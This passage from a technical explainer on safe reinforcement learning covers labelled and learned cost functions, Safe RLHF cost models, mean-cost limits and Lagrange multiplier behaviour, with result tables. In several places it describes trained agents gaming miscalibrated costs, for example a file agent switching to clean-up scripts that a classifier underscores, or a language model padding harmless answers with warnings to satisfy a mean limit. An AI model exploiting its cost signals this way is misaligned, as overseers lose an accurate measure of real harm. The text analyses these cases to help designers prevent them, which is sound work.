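The first four tasks below used one label per episode and a cost limit of zero, so the last column gives the share of steps with a violation. The last two used one label per step and cost limits of 40 and 35.

| Task | Return with true costs | Return with RLSF | Violations or cost with RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 45.3 | 36.4 | 1.9% of steps |
| CarCircle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.54% of steps |
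| HalfCheetah | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.06% of steps |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.05% of steps |
| PointGoal | 26.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 (limit 40) |
| PointPush | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30.5 (limit 35) |

The comparison is biased against RLSF because its figures are averages over six runs, while the figures for true costs come from the best run. Whole-episode labels worked well where the hazard depended on speed or position. On Walker2d, they reduced the return by about 6%.

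The researchers labelled single steps in the Goal and Push tasks because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. They did the same in their driving tasks because an untrained driver would have made every longer segment unsafe. PointGoal needed labels for an average of 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million judgements, while PointCircle needed labels for about 890 episodes. A script can supply as many labels as PointGoal needed, but paying people to do so would be too expensive.

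A cost function learned from labels on one robot can sometimes be reused to train another. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost function on a simple robot, the Point, and used it without further labels to train a four-legged one, the Doggo. They left measurements of the robot's own body out of the cost function so that it depended only on the surroundings. On the Goal task, the Doggo reached an average cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when trained with true costs.

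### Learning which step led to a rejection

*TraCeS* starts from even less information. The labeller accepts or rejects an episode, or the part of it up to some checkpoint, and the designer does not have to specify a cost function or a cost limit. The method assumes that once an episode becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

Its model processes an episode step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable, and training fits this product to the accept/reject labels. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. Suppose the factors in a four-step episode are 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99. The predicted probability of acceptance is about 0.10, and the costs are 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.01, so the third step accounts for almost all of the episode's cost.

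Under RLSF, all four steps would receive the unsafe label. With this method, a harmless step in a rejected episode can keep a factor near 1 if similar steps are common in accepted episodes. The model also uses information from earlier steps, so it can treat the same action differently in different contexts. The method fits the product of these factors, which Chirra and colleagues avoided. To keep training stable, it sums the factors' logarithms and prevents any of them from falling below −7.

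*TraCeS* also changes the constraint, requiring that a given share of episodes be acceptable (90% in the main experiments) rather than limiting average cost. To get a sum that Lagrangian training can handle, it limits the average total step cost per episode to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is stricter than the 90% requirement. If the model gave accepted episodes a probability of 1 and rejected ones 0.01, each rejected episode would have a total cost of 4.6, and the constraint would allow only 2.3% of episodes to be rejected instead of 10%.

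*TraCeS* had an average cost below 25 on each of eight tasks where the script rejected episodes with a total cost above 25. The researchers gave RLSF this limit, but its average cost exceeded 25 on one task and was below 6 on five others. Such low costs are what one would expect if false alarms had made the enforced limit too strict. *TraCeS* earned a higher return than RLSF on six of the eight tasks and needed fewer labelled episodes on six. RLSF did better on Walker2d, with a return of 2,798 and a cost of 0.3, compared with 2,211 and 24.1 for *TraCeS*.

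The learned step costs usually peaked around when an episode's true total crossed 25. This pattern is useful for avoiding rejection, but it does not identify every hazard. The first 20 violations in an episode might receive low costs because many accepted episodes also contain 20 violations. A designer who wants to count hazards should therefore not use these costs as step labels.

The paper also includes a small test in which a person labelled whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per run, policies trained with the paper's method avoided falling more often than those trained with RLSF. Falling is easy to see, so the test is weak evidence about hazards on which people disagree.

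RLSF collects labels only for episodes with states that the labeller has not yet seen, and *TraCeS* only for those whose estimated cost is most uncertain. This reduces labelling work, but the selected episodes are not a random sample, so the share of unsafe labels among them is a poor estimate of how often the policy is unsafe.

### Why comparisons can understate cost

The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each episode a score, here a learned cost C, and sets the probability that a labeller judges episode 1 safer than episode 2 to

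1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the answers. A separate safe-or-unsafe label for each episode fixes the zero point, so safe episodes should score below 0 and unsafe ones above it.

Once the model ranks a terrible episode clearly above a mildly unsafe one, training does little to push their scores further apart. Suppose nine episodes each have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200, because a first collision led to many more. The true average is 29. If the model scores the nine at 10 and the worst at 40, it ranks the episodes correctly, but the average drops to 13 and the policy appears to meet a limit of 20.

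*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* identifies this as the main weakness of plain comparisons. Its own method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone": the training loss pushes unsafe episodes above a positive value δ instead of just above 0. That inflates the cost of unsafe episodes and brings the average closer to the truth. The paper compares the methods on three navigation tasks, with five runs each. Every cell gives the return, then the true cost:

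| Task and limit | True costs | PbCRL | Plain comparisons | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

Policies trained with plain comparisons exceeded the cost limit on all three tasks, while RLSF's were so cautious that they barely did the tasks. The paper attributes RLSF's poor results to learning from labels on whole episodes. On Goal, RLSF's learned cost was 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. If it missed no hazards, it flagged about 8% of safe steps. A uniform false-alarm rate of 2% would be enough to use up a limit of 20 in 1,000 steps.

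Classification accuracy would not have revealed these problems. On Button, the model trained on plain comparisons classified episodes as safe or unsafe with 82% accuracy, slightly better than PbCRL's 80%, yet the resulting policy exceeded the limit by 10.8. An episode with a cost of 45 and one with a cost of 200 count equally toward accuracy if the model classifies both as unsafe.

The dead zone δ also needs tuning. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts δ until the model classifies the same share of episodes as unsafe as the labeller does. If the labeller misses hazards, PbCRL would therefore lower δ and loosen the constraint.

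### What corrupted comparisons do to the learned cost

The same paper's noise test, mentioned earlier only for PbCRL, also covered plain comparisons. Goal is the navigation task, and Block is the highway driving task with a blocked road. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much the learned cost distribution would have to change to match the true one, so lower is better.

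| Corrupted labels | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, plain comparisons | Block, PbCRL | Block, plain comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, 5% noise increased PbCRL's distance by almost half, and at 30% noise PbCRL had lost its advantage. On Block, the two methods performed about equally well at every noise level.

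The noise test has no reported returns or violations, so its practical consequences are uncertain. With clean labels, methods with a larger distance also had a larger gap between true cost and the limit (1.5 for PbCRL on Goal, 6.9 for plain comparisons and 11.8 for RLSF), but plain comparisons were above the limit and RLSF was below it. A distance of 82.8 therefore suggests that a policy trained on such labels would miss its limit by a wide margin, but it could miss in either direction. The test also uses a single noise rate, so it cannot separate the effects of missed hazards and false alarms. A labeller who always overlooks the same hazard could do more damage than random noise at the same rate.

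### Creating false alarms on purpose

Some datasets contain hardly any hazards to label. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, the data contain no collisions, but they do include states from which the robot would have crashed a moment later. A method that treats all these data as safe can learn a policy that enters those states.

Xue and colleagues address this with PROCO, which learns from a fixed dataset. A language model receives a description of the task, the observations and the safety rule, and writes a cost function as a short program. The prompt includes instructions to be somewhat conservative and to count near-violations as unsafe. The program must flag every one of about 100 known unsafe samples and 10% to 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

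In one task, a robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch pillars. The first program used a distance of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and flagged 2% of safe samples. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

These targets amount to a false-alarm rate α of 10–30% and a miss rate β as close to zero as possible. Even with random sampling, a perfect score on 100 samples would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. PROCO then learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates what could happen after each recorded state, and uses the program to label the results. The wide margin helps because the simulation reaches a state labeled unsafe in fewer steps, so its errors have less time to build up.

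Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 tasks, using data from which they had removed the violations. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe. The arrows run from the original method to the version with PROCO:

| Method | Safe tasks of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
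| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

Safety improved greatly, and reward fell by half or more. Some of the lost reward had been earned by breaking the rules, so the table overstates how much reward was lost to false alarms. A narrower comparison suggests that tuning the program sacrificed little reward. With FISOR, allowing the language model ten rounds of feedback instead of none reduced average cost from 1.45 to 0.60, while average reward went from 0.15 to 0.14.

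The benefit depends on violations being scarce in the data. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still made FISOR safer but lowered its reward. A method that has plenty of labelled hazards can learn where the danger begins, so it has less need for a wide margin.

### Why the limit must change with the labels

PROCO aims for zero violations and uses its labels to decide which states to avoid. A Lagrangian constraint instead compares the sum of the labels with d, so the same program would have a different effect. In a 1,000-step episode with few real hazards, an agent that behaved as in the original data would collect roughly 100 to 300 false alarms. A limit of 25 set for real collisions would then apply mostly to near misses.

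These false alarms, unlike random ones, occur in predictable places, so the agent can avoid them by keeping its distance. If the designer leaves d at 25, the agent takes long detours or, where the goal is next to an obstacle, stops attempting the task. To allow 25 real hazards at α = 20% and no misses, the designer would have to set the labelled limit to 200 + 0.8 × 25 = 220.

A limit of 220 is right only while α stays at 20%. If the agent learns to avoid most near misses and α falls to 5%, the same limit allows (220 − 50)/0.95, or about 179 real hazards. The labels give a near miss and a collision the same cost of 1, so the agent can replace near misses with collisions and stay within the limit.

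Chirra and colleagues face a version of this problem with RLSF. In CarCircle, they raised the cost limit by a constant to compensate for false alarms, and larger constants gave better results. Their safety guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate of cost, and nobody knows that overestimate in advance.

The designer can avoid guessing by using the split suggested earlier for the file agent. In that split, the designer uses the conservative program to guide the policy update and sets λ by comparing reviewers' counts of real hazards in a random sample of episodes with the original limit of 25.

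## Using hazard scores as costs when they are miscalibrated

A designer can turn a classifier's scores into cost labels with a threshold, as RLSF does, or use the scores themselves as costs. The two methods can give very different total costs for the same behaviour, and which total is closer to the true cost depends on the policy.

### Thresholded labels and summed scores

Suppose an agent takes 20 hazardous steps in an average episode of 1,000. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier uses only four scores, all calibrated for this policy:

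| Score | Steps per episode | Real hazards | Sum of scores | Labels at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 800 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The scores sum to the true cost of 20, while the thresholded labels sum to 10, from eight real hazards and two false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would raise the labels' total to 50, and no threshold gives 20.

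The sum is right because, among steps with a calibrated score of s, a share s is hazardous, so the scores of those steps add up to the expected number of hazards among them. This is true at every score, even if the classifier is bad at telling hazardous steps from safe ones. A classifier that gave every step a score of 0.02 would also be calibrated for this policy, and its scores would also add up to 20. The multiplier update would then receive the correct total, but the costs wouldn't help the policy update favor safer actions, because every action would have the same cost.

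A threshold also leaves some hazards out of the cost. The 40 steps with a score of 0.2 contain eight real hazards but add nothing to the thresholded cost, so the agent can take more such steps without penalty. With summed scores, each such step adds 0.2 to the cost.

Summing the scores lets small errors in low scores accumulate, because most steps have low scores. If the classifier gave the 800 nearly safe steps 0.015 instead of 0.005, the total would rise by 8, but the thresholded labels would stay the same.

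### When the agent becomes safer than its calibration data

Calibration depends on the data as well as on the classifier, and training changes the data. Suppose the designer calibrates the classifier on an early policy, with 2% of steps hazardous, and training then brings that share down to 0.2%. Assume that hazardous steps still get the same mix of scores as before, and so do safe steps. Bayes' rule then gives the new meaning of a score:

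new odds = old odds × (odds of a hazard now / odds of a hazard before)

A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The overall odds of a hazard fell from 0.02/0.98 to 0.002/0.998, a factor of about 0.098, so a score of 0.5 now corresponds to odds of 0.098, or a probability of about 9%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.8 now corresponds to a probability of 28%, and a score of 0.2 to 2.4%.

The classifier still outputs the old scores, so their sum is now too high. In the example, scores average 0.401 on hazardous steps and 0.0122 on safe steps. With two hazardous and 998 safe steps, the scores add up to 13.0. True cost has fallen by 90%, from 20 to 2, but the summed score has fallen by only 35%.

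With b for the average score of hazardous steps and a for that of safe steps, the total is

summed score = aH + (b − a)J

This is the formula for noisy labels, with a in place of the false-alarm rate α and b in place of 1 − β. For the example, it gives 12.2 + 0.389J. A limit of 13 would therefore push the agent down to two real hazards per episode, however much reward it lost. No policy could meet a limit of 10, because it is below the floor of 12.2.

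The summed score equals the true cost only at J = 20, the cost of the policy that supplied the calibration data. The constraint is too strict for limits below 20 and too lax for limits above it. For example, a limit of 25 allows 32.9 hazards. A designer who can calibrate only once should therefore collect the data from a policy whose cost is close to the intended limit.

Thresholded labels are more accurate than summed scores for the safer agent. Thresholding gives 2.8 hazards per episode when the true number is two, although it detected only half the hazards under the earlier policy.

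A change of this size occurred in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a language model in three rounds. The share of the model's responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. If the distribution of scores had stayed the same among harmful responses and among harmless ones, a score of 0.5 that was calibrated for the first model would correspond to about a 2% chance of harm for the last. *Safe RLHF* trained a new cost model in each round, on responses from the newest language model, so each round began with a cost model suited to its starting policy. *BeaverTails* (2023) instead used one static cost model to score a language model before and after safety training, and the scores shifted towards safety. With a static cost model, it is impossible to tell how much of such a shift comes from safer responses and how much from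 the cost model's errors on a new kind of response.

### When low scores understate the cost

The error reverses, and the scores underestimate the cost, if the agent becomes more hazardous than the policy that produced the calibration data. This can happen when the data come from a cautious policy, such as human demonstrations, and pursuing reward then leads the agent into more hazards. If a score of 0.5 was calibrated when 0.2% of steps were hazardous, it corresponds to a hazard probability of about 91% when 2% are. If the designer recalibrated the example classifier for the agent with two hazards per episode, its scores would add up to only 4.2 per episode for an agent with 20. Under a limit of 5, λ would fall even though the true cost was four times the limit.

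The mix of scores within a class can also change during training. Suppose the file agent used to delete files directly, and the classifier gave its destructive deletions high scores. The agent now runs 60 clean-up scripts per episode, each with a score of 0.01, and one script in ten destroys something. The scripts add 0.6 to the summed score and 6 to the true cost, so the agent appears to satisfy its limit of 2. Some such drift is likely in any run, because training removes the hazards with high scores first, and the policy can also learn to choose actions that the classifier scores too low.

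Bayes' rule doesn't help here. A designer who noticed only that high scores had become rare might conclude that hazards had become rare too and lower all the scores, including the scripts' scores, which are already ten times too low.

### The Safe RLHF cost model

The scores so far were meant as probabilities, but language-model training often uses cost scores that are not. In the standard example, Dai and colleagues added a separate cost model and a Lagrange multiplier to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Each response to a prompt is one episode, and the cost model gives the whole response a single number, C, which can be negative.

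Crowdworkers supplied two kinds of data. They labelled each response safe or harmful, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they judged which of two responses to the same prompt was more harmful. Apart from a small regularisation term, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here response 1 is the more harmful response, s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison, and the other two set the boundary between harmless and harmful responses at zero.

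If the model learned only from the safe/harmful labels, C would be the log-odds of harm, and the designer could convert it into a probability, σ(C), and check its calibration. But the model also learns from comparisons, which make C reflect how much worse one response is than another, even if both are harmless. As a result, σ(C) need not match the frequency of harm.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this is a serious flaw because k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels and push up the score of the less safe of two harmless responses. It gives two examples of harmless responses that the older cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while its own classifier scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. Two examples don't establish how common the error is. The loss also includes two label terms for every comparison, which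 weakens the counting argument.

When Dai and colleagues removed the comparisons and used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less. In their account, the comparisons give the policy a direction to improve in, and the multiplier update uses the labels to check whether the constraint holds.

### What a limit on the mean allows

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they instead required the mean of C to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the second and third.

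Suppose 90% of a model's responses score −2 and 10% score +10, and the sign of every score is correct. The mean is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

The mean score satisfies the constraint C ≤ 0, so λ falls even though one response in ten is harmful. A stricter limit of −3 might not remove any of the harm, because the model can also meet it by lowering the score of its harmless responses from −2 to about −4.4, for instance by adding more warnings.

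Costs of 0 and 1 avoid this problem because a harmless response never scores below zero, so it can't offset a harmful one. Their mean is the share of harmful responses, which is 10% here.

This flaw is separate from miscalibration. The cost model in the example classifies every response correctly, yet the constraint fails to limit harm. If the designer converted the scores into probabilities, −2 would become 0.12 and +10 would become almost 1, for a mean of about 0.21. That is about twice the real share of harmful responses. This second error is miscalibration, because none of the responses with a probability of 0.12 are harmful. Recalibration would correct the mean probability but would not fix a constraint on the mean of C.

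Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the first problem "safety compensation". Their own method, RePO, ignores how far a score lies below zero and penalises only max(C, 0). They compared it with Safe RLHF on two language models:

| Model and method | Mean cost | Responses scoring 0 or less | Change in mean reward |
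|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model had a mean cost far below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses scored as harmful. The table is weaker evidence that RePO's penalty is what helped, because RePO also reached a lower mean cost. The same cost model guided the training and scored the results, so its errors affect both. GPT-4, judging responses to a largely different set of prompts, also rated 68.6% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 45.9% for the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF.

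Noisy scores are a problem for RePO because its penalty weight grows with the average of max(C, 0) and never falls, which amounts to setting a limit of zero on that average. A few harmless responses that wrongly score above zero are enough to keep raising the weight until it reaches the designer's cap.

### Why a limit on a learned score has no fixed meaning

Unlike a limit of 25 collisions, which means the same thing in any run, the meaning of a limit of −3 on a learned score depends on how the designer trained the cost model. For example, in the second and third rounds, but not the first, Dai and colleagues added a term to the cost model's loss that pulls all scores towards zero. The same score could therefore stand for different degrees of harm in different rounds.

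The zero point can also be arbitrary. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train their cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 3 to every score therefore leaves the training loss unchanged but raises the mean by 3, which can put a model that met the limit over it. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. The paper's high-confidence test bounds the mean of this learned score, so it can't guarantee any particular rate of real harm.

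Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give an example of how hard such limits are to interpret. They updated λ with one of the cost models from the Safe RLHF project and evaluated the resulting language models with another:

| Limit on the first model's score | Mean cost on the second model | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
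| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

They used a limit of 1.495 because they thought it gave a good trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. One can't tell from this number how many harmful responses the limit allows. It is on the harmful side of zero for the first cost model, but a slightly lower limit, 1.4, produced a mean cost on the harmless side for the second. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 coincided with increases of 1.5 in cost and 5.7 in reward.

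The table gives one value per setting and doesn't report the spread between runs, so the large jump may be partly chance. The figures also fit poorly with the paper's presentation of the adjustable multiplier as an improvement. A version with λ fixed at 3 had a mean cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.14 on the same test, both better than the run at 1.495. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but a designer would still have to find a usable limit by trial and error.

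Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) still limit mean learned cost in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They leave the language model unchanged and use reward minus λ times cost to choose among its responses. They find λ by searching on a small set of prompts and call this step calibration, by which they mean making the mean score match the limit rather than making scores match the frequency of harm. They warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the set.

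### Recalibrating on the current policy

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the current policy's steps and adjust the scores to match those labels. If only the share of hazards has changed, adding one constant to the log-odds of every score is enough. In the example where hazards fell from 2% to 0.2%, the constant is ln 0.098, or about −2.3, which lowers a score of 0.5 to about 0.09. If the file agent has switched from deletions to scripts, the designer needs a separate correction for each kind of action.

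Estimating the hazard rate takes more labels as hazards become rarer. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 steps contain about two hazards. The designer needs around 25 hazards, and so about 12,500 labelled steps, to estimate the rate to within about 20% (one standard error). The designer also has to repeat the estimate as the policy changes. *TraCeS* keeps collecting labels on new episodes because its constraint is accurate only if its model is accurate on the current policy's behaviour.

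The theoretical version of Du and colleagues' algorithm updates the multiplier without a cost model. In each round, annotators label a fresh sample of the current model's responses as safe or unsafe, judging each response several times. The algorithm converts each response's share of "unsafe" labels into log-odds and averages these across responses. If every label for a response is "safe", its log-odds are minus infinity, so a practical version would have to cap them. Averaging the labels directly avoids this problem and gives the share of unsafe responses. In their experiments, Du and colleagues used a learned cost model instead because human labels were too expensive.

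### Limiting the probability or the distribution of harm

The designer can also limit the probability of harm, for example to 2% of responses. Because 10% of its responses are harmful, the model with scores of −2 and +10 would violate this limit, and λ would rise. *TraCeS* requires 90% of episodes to be acceptable and describes this requirement as "scale-free", meaning that it doesn't depend on the units of cost or the length of the task.

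A limit on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the estimate of that probability. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to detect harmful responses about images. When trained on plain safe/unsafe labels, the guard flagged 47% of harmless cases. With labels that also graded harm as minor, moderate or severe, it flagged 20%, but its miss rate rose from 7% to 13%. If 2% of a model's responses were harmful, the guard trained on graded labels would still flag about 21% of all responses. A designer who compared that figure with a 2% limit would wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the limit about tenfold.

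A third option is to constrain the whole distribution of cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that, for any score, the trained model has no larger a share of responses above that score than a reference model does. Suppose 95% of the reference model's responses score −1 and 5% score +5, for a mean of −0.7. A model with 90% of its responses at −2 and 10% at +10 has a lower mean, −0.8, but fails the test because 10% of its responses score above zero, compared with 5% for the reference model. The paper reports that models trained with this constraint were less harmful than models trained with a limit on mean cost, and similarly helpful.

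This test depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to all of them or stretching the scale doesn't change the result, so the designer doesn't have to find a number like 1.495. But the test only compares the trained model with a reference model. If the reference model's responses are harmful 53% of the time, as in the first round of Safe RLHF, the constraint would accept a trained model with the same rate. And if the trained model produces a new kind of harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless, the score distribution makes the trained model look safer than it is.

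## Why the multiplier grows without bound or oscillates

The multiplier λ can settle only if training can bring the cost used to update it down to the limit. Otherwise, λ keeps rising. This happens either when the cost from false alarms alone exceeds the limit, or when λ is updated with the true cost but the policy is trained on labels that miss the hazard. Even when the limit is within reach, λ may oscillate around the right value.

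### False alarms above the limit

In the 1,000-step task with a limit of 25 and a false-alarm rate of α = 3%, an agent that causes no hazards still has a labelled cost of 30. This exceeds the limit by 5, and real hazards only increase the excess. With η = 0.035, each plain update raises λ by at least 0.175. A run of 35 million steps with 20 episodes per update has 1,750 updates, which together raise λ by at least 306.

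Many implementations divide the policy update by 1 + λ, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost has the rest. At λ = 306, reward has 0.3% of the weight, and the policy changes almost entirely in response to cost labels. If the agent has already stopped causing hazards, those labels are all false alarms, and uniform false alarms don't favour any action. Standardising the advantages makes this worse, because it gives cost advantages the same spread as reward advantages even when the cost advantages vary only by chance. The policy then drifts more or less at random and can lose what it learned about the task.

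With Adam, λ rises more slowly but just as steadily. Adam's steps stay close to 0.035 whatever the size of the excess, as long as it stays positive, so 1,750 updates add about 61 to λ and leave reward with 1.6% of the weight.

A steady rise in λ doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since correct labels can produce the same curve if the limit is out of reach or zero. In the simulated battles of Shmueli and Shperberg, the limit was zero lost units and the cost was exact. Cost can't be negative, so it was never below the limit and λ never fell. After 100,000 steps, λ was between 0.025 and 0.54 on the five maps for which they give values.

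They also prove a bound that helps in reading such curves. Under the plain update, the average excess over K updates is at most

(final λ − initial λ) / (ηK)

and it equals this value if λ never hits zero. In the example, 306/(0.035 × 1,750) gives back the excess of 5. The bound also means that a persistent excess forces λ to grow at least in proportion to the number of updates. If λ grows more slowly than that, the average cost meets the limit in the long run. But "cost" here is whatever the multiplier update receives, so if that is labelled cost, the bound doesn't limit true cost.

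### When the policy update misses the hazard

Earlier sections suggested letting reviewers' counts of real hazards set λ while a classifier guides the policy. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which this arrangement fails completely. The task lasts one step, the limit is zero, and the agent has two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The learned cost model has never seen the hazard, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both. Training then goes as follows:

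1. The policy update values the safe action at 0 and the unsafe action at 1 − λ × 0 = 1.
2. The agent takes the unsafe action.
3. The true cost is 1, which exceeds the limit by 1, so λ rises by η.
4. The next policy update arrives at the same two values, whatever λ is.

With η = 0.035, λ would reach 35 after 1,000 updates without any change in the policy. With correct costs, the unsafe action would be worth 1 − λ, and the agent would switch to the safe one once λ passed 1, after 29 updates.

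Even poor labels can prevent this outcome. If they flag the hazard one time in ten, the unsafe action is worth 1 − 0.1λ, and the agent switches away from it when λ passes 10, after 286 updates. Random misses therefore delay the correction, but the agent can't correct for a hazard that the labels always miss. Learning a cost function can turn random misses into consistent ones, as RLSF's majority vote does when the labeller misses most cases of a hazard.

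When the agent has other options, a rising λ can even increase true cost. Suppose the file agent can free disk space in two ways. Deleting files earns a reward of 0.6 and destroys something 5% of the time, and the classifier always catches it. Running a clean-up script earns 0.5 and destroys something 10% of the time, and the classifier never catches it. In the policy update, deletion is worth 0.6 − 0.05λ and the script is worth 0.5. Once λ passes 2, the agent switches to scripts, which doubles the true cost and makes λ rise faster.

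The table gives the outcome for a single hazard, depending on which cost each update uses:

| Cost that sets λ | Accurate labels in the policy update | Policy labels that miss the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | λ can settle with true cost at or below the limit | λ grows without bound and the hazard continues |
| Labels that miss the hazard | λ falls to zero, so the policy update gives the hazard no weight | λ falls to zero, and the policy update would ignore the hazard at any λ |

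Growth without bound is at least visible in a training log. In the bottom row, λ gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Shmueli and Shperberg also observed the favourable case, on robots whose joints several agents control together. The cost model's average error was at most 0.004 per step, against a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, λ climbed to 0.64 while cost was too high, then fell and settled. On one version of the four-legged Ant, λ stayed at zero until costs appeared after about 400,000 steps. On another version, cost never reached the limit and λ stayed at zero throughout. Eventual settling did not prevent violations during training. On the first Ant version, mean cost reached 83 at 800,000 steps before falling back below 25.

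### What different multipliers did in practice

To find out whether the cost model or the multiplier caused missed limits, Shmueli and Shperberg trained the same learner with different rules for λ. One test was the battle described earlier, in which a team of eight units has a limit of zero losses. The cost is the number of units lost. If any enemies remain at the end, survivors generally count too, so a team that avoids combat has the full cost of 8.

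| Rule for λ | Final λ | Mean cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Plain update from predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Plain update from real cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID update from real cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

At λ = 1, which weights cost and reward equally in this algorithm, mean cost was a third of its value without a penalty, and the team won more often. The cost model was therefore good enough for the policy to learn to lose fewer units, and the plain update hadn't raised λ far enough.

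The PID result shows how a high multiplier can keep itself high. One term of the PID rule equaled the current excess, so λ jumped to 8 as soon as an episode had a cost of 8. The agents then avoided combat, but avoiding it also had a cost of 8, so λ stayed high. False alarms could have the same effect. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps still gets 30 false alarms at α = 3%, so giving up on the task doesn't lower λ either.

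The researchers repeated the comparison on HalfCheetah, where cost counts the steps on which the robot exceeds a speed limit. Each cell gives the mean reward, then the mean cost:

| Rule for λ | Limit of 5 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 1,974 / 18.2 | 2,527 / 16.6 |
| Plain update, step size ten times as large | 1,481 / 4.6 | 1,149 / 0.0 |
| Plain update, starting at λ = 1 | 2,266 / 4.0 | 2,605 / 19.1 |
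| Plain update from predicted cost | 1,971 / 29.1 | 1,913 / 87.0 |
| PID update | 2,077 / 6.1 | 1,555 / 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1, first set of runs | 1,954 / 0.6 | 2,282 / 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set of runs | 1,985 / 2.4 | 1,905 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 / 473.7 | 2,550 / 399.5 |

Each mean comes from only three runs, which in some cases varied enormously, so small differences between means are weak evidence. The plain update missed the tight limit mainly because λ started near zero and rose slowly. A larger step size fixed that but reduced reward by 25%, and at the looser limit it reduced reward by 55% to lower a cost that was already acceptable. If λ is still rising at the end of a run, it may therefore also be because the run was too short for the step size.

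### Caps and fixed penalties

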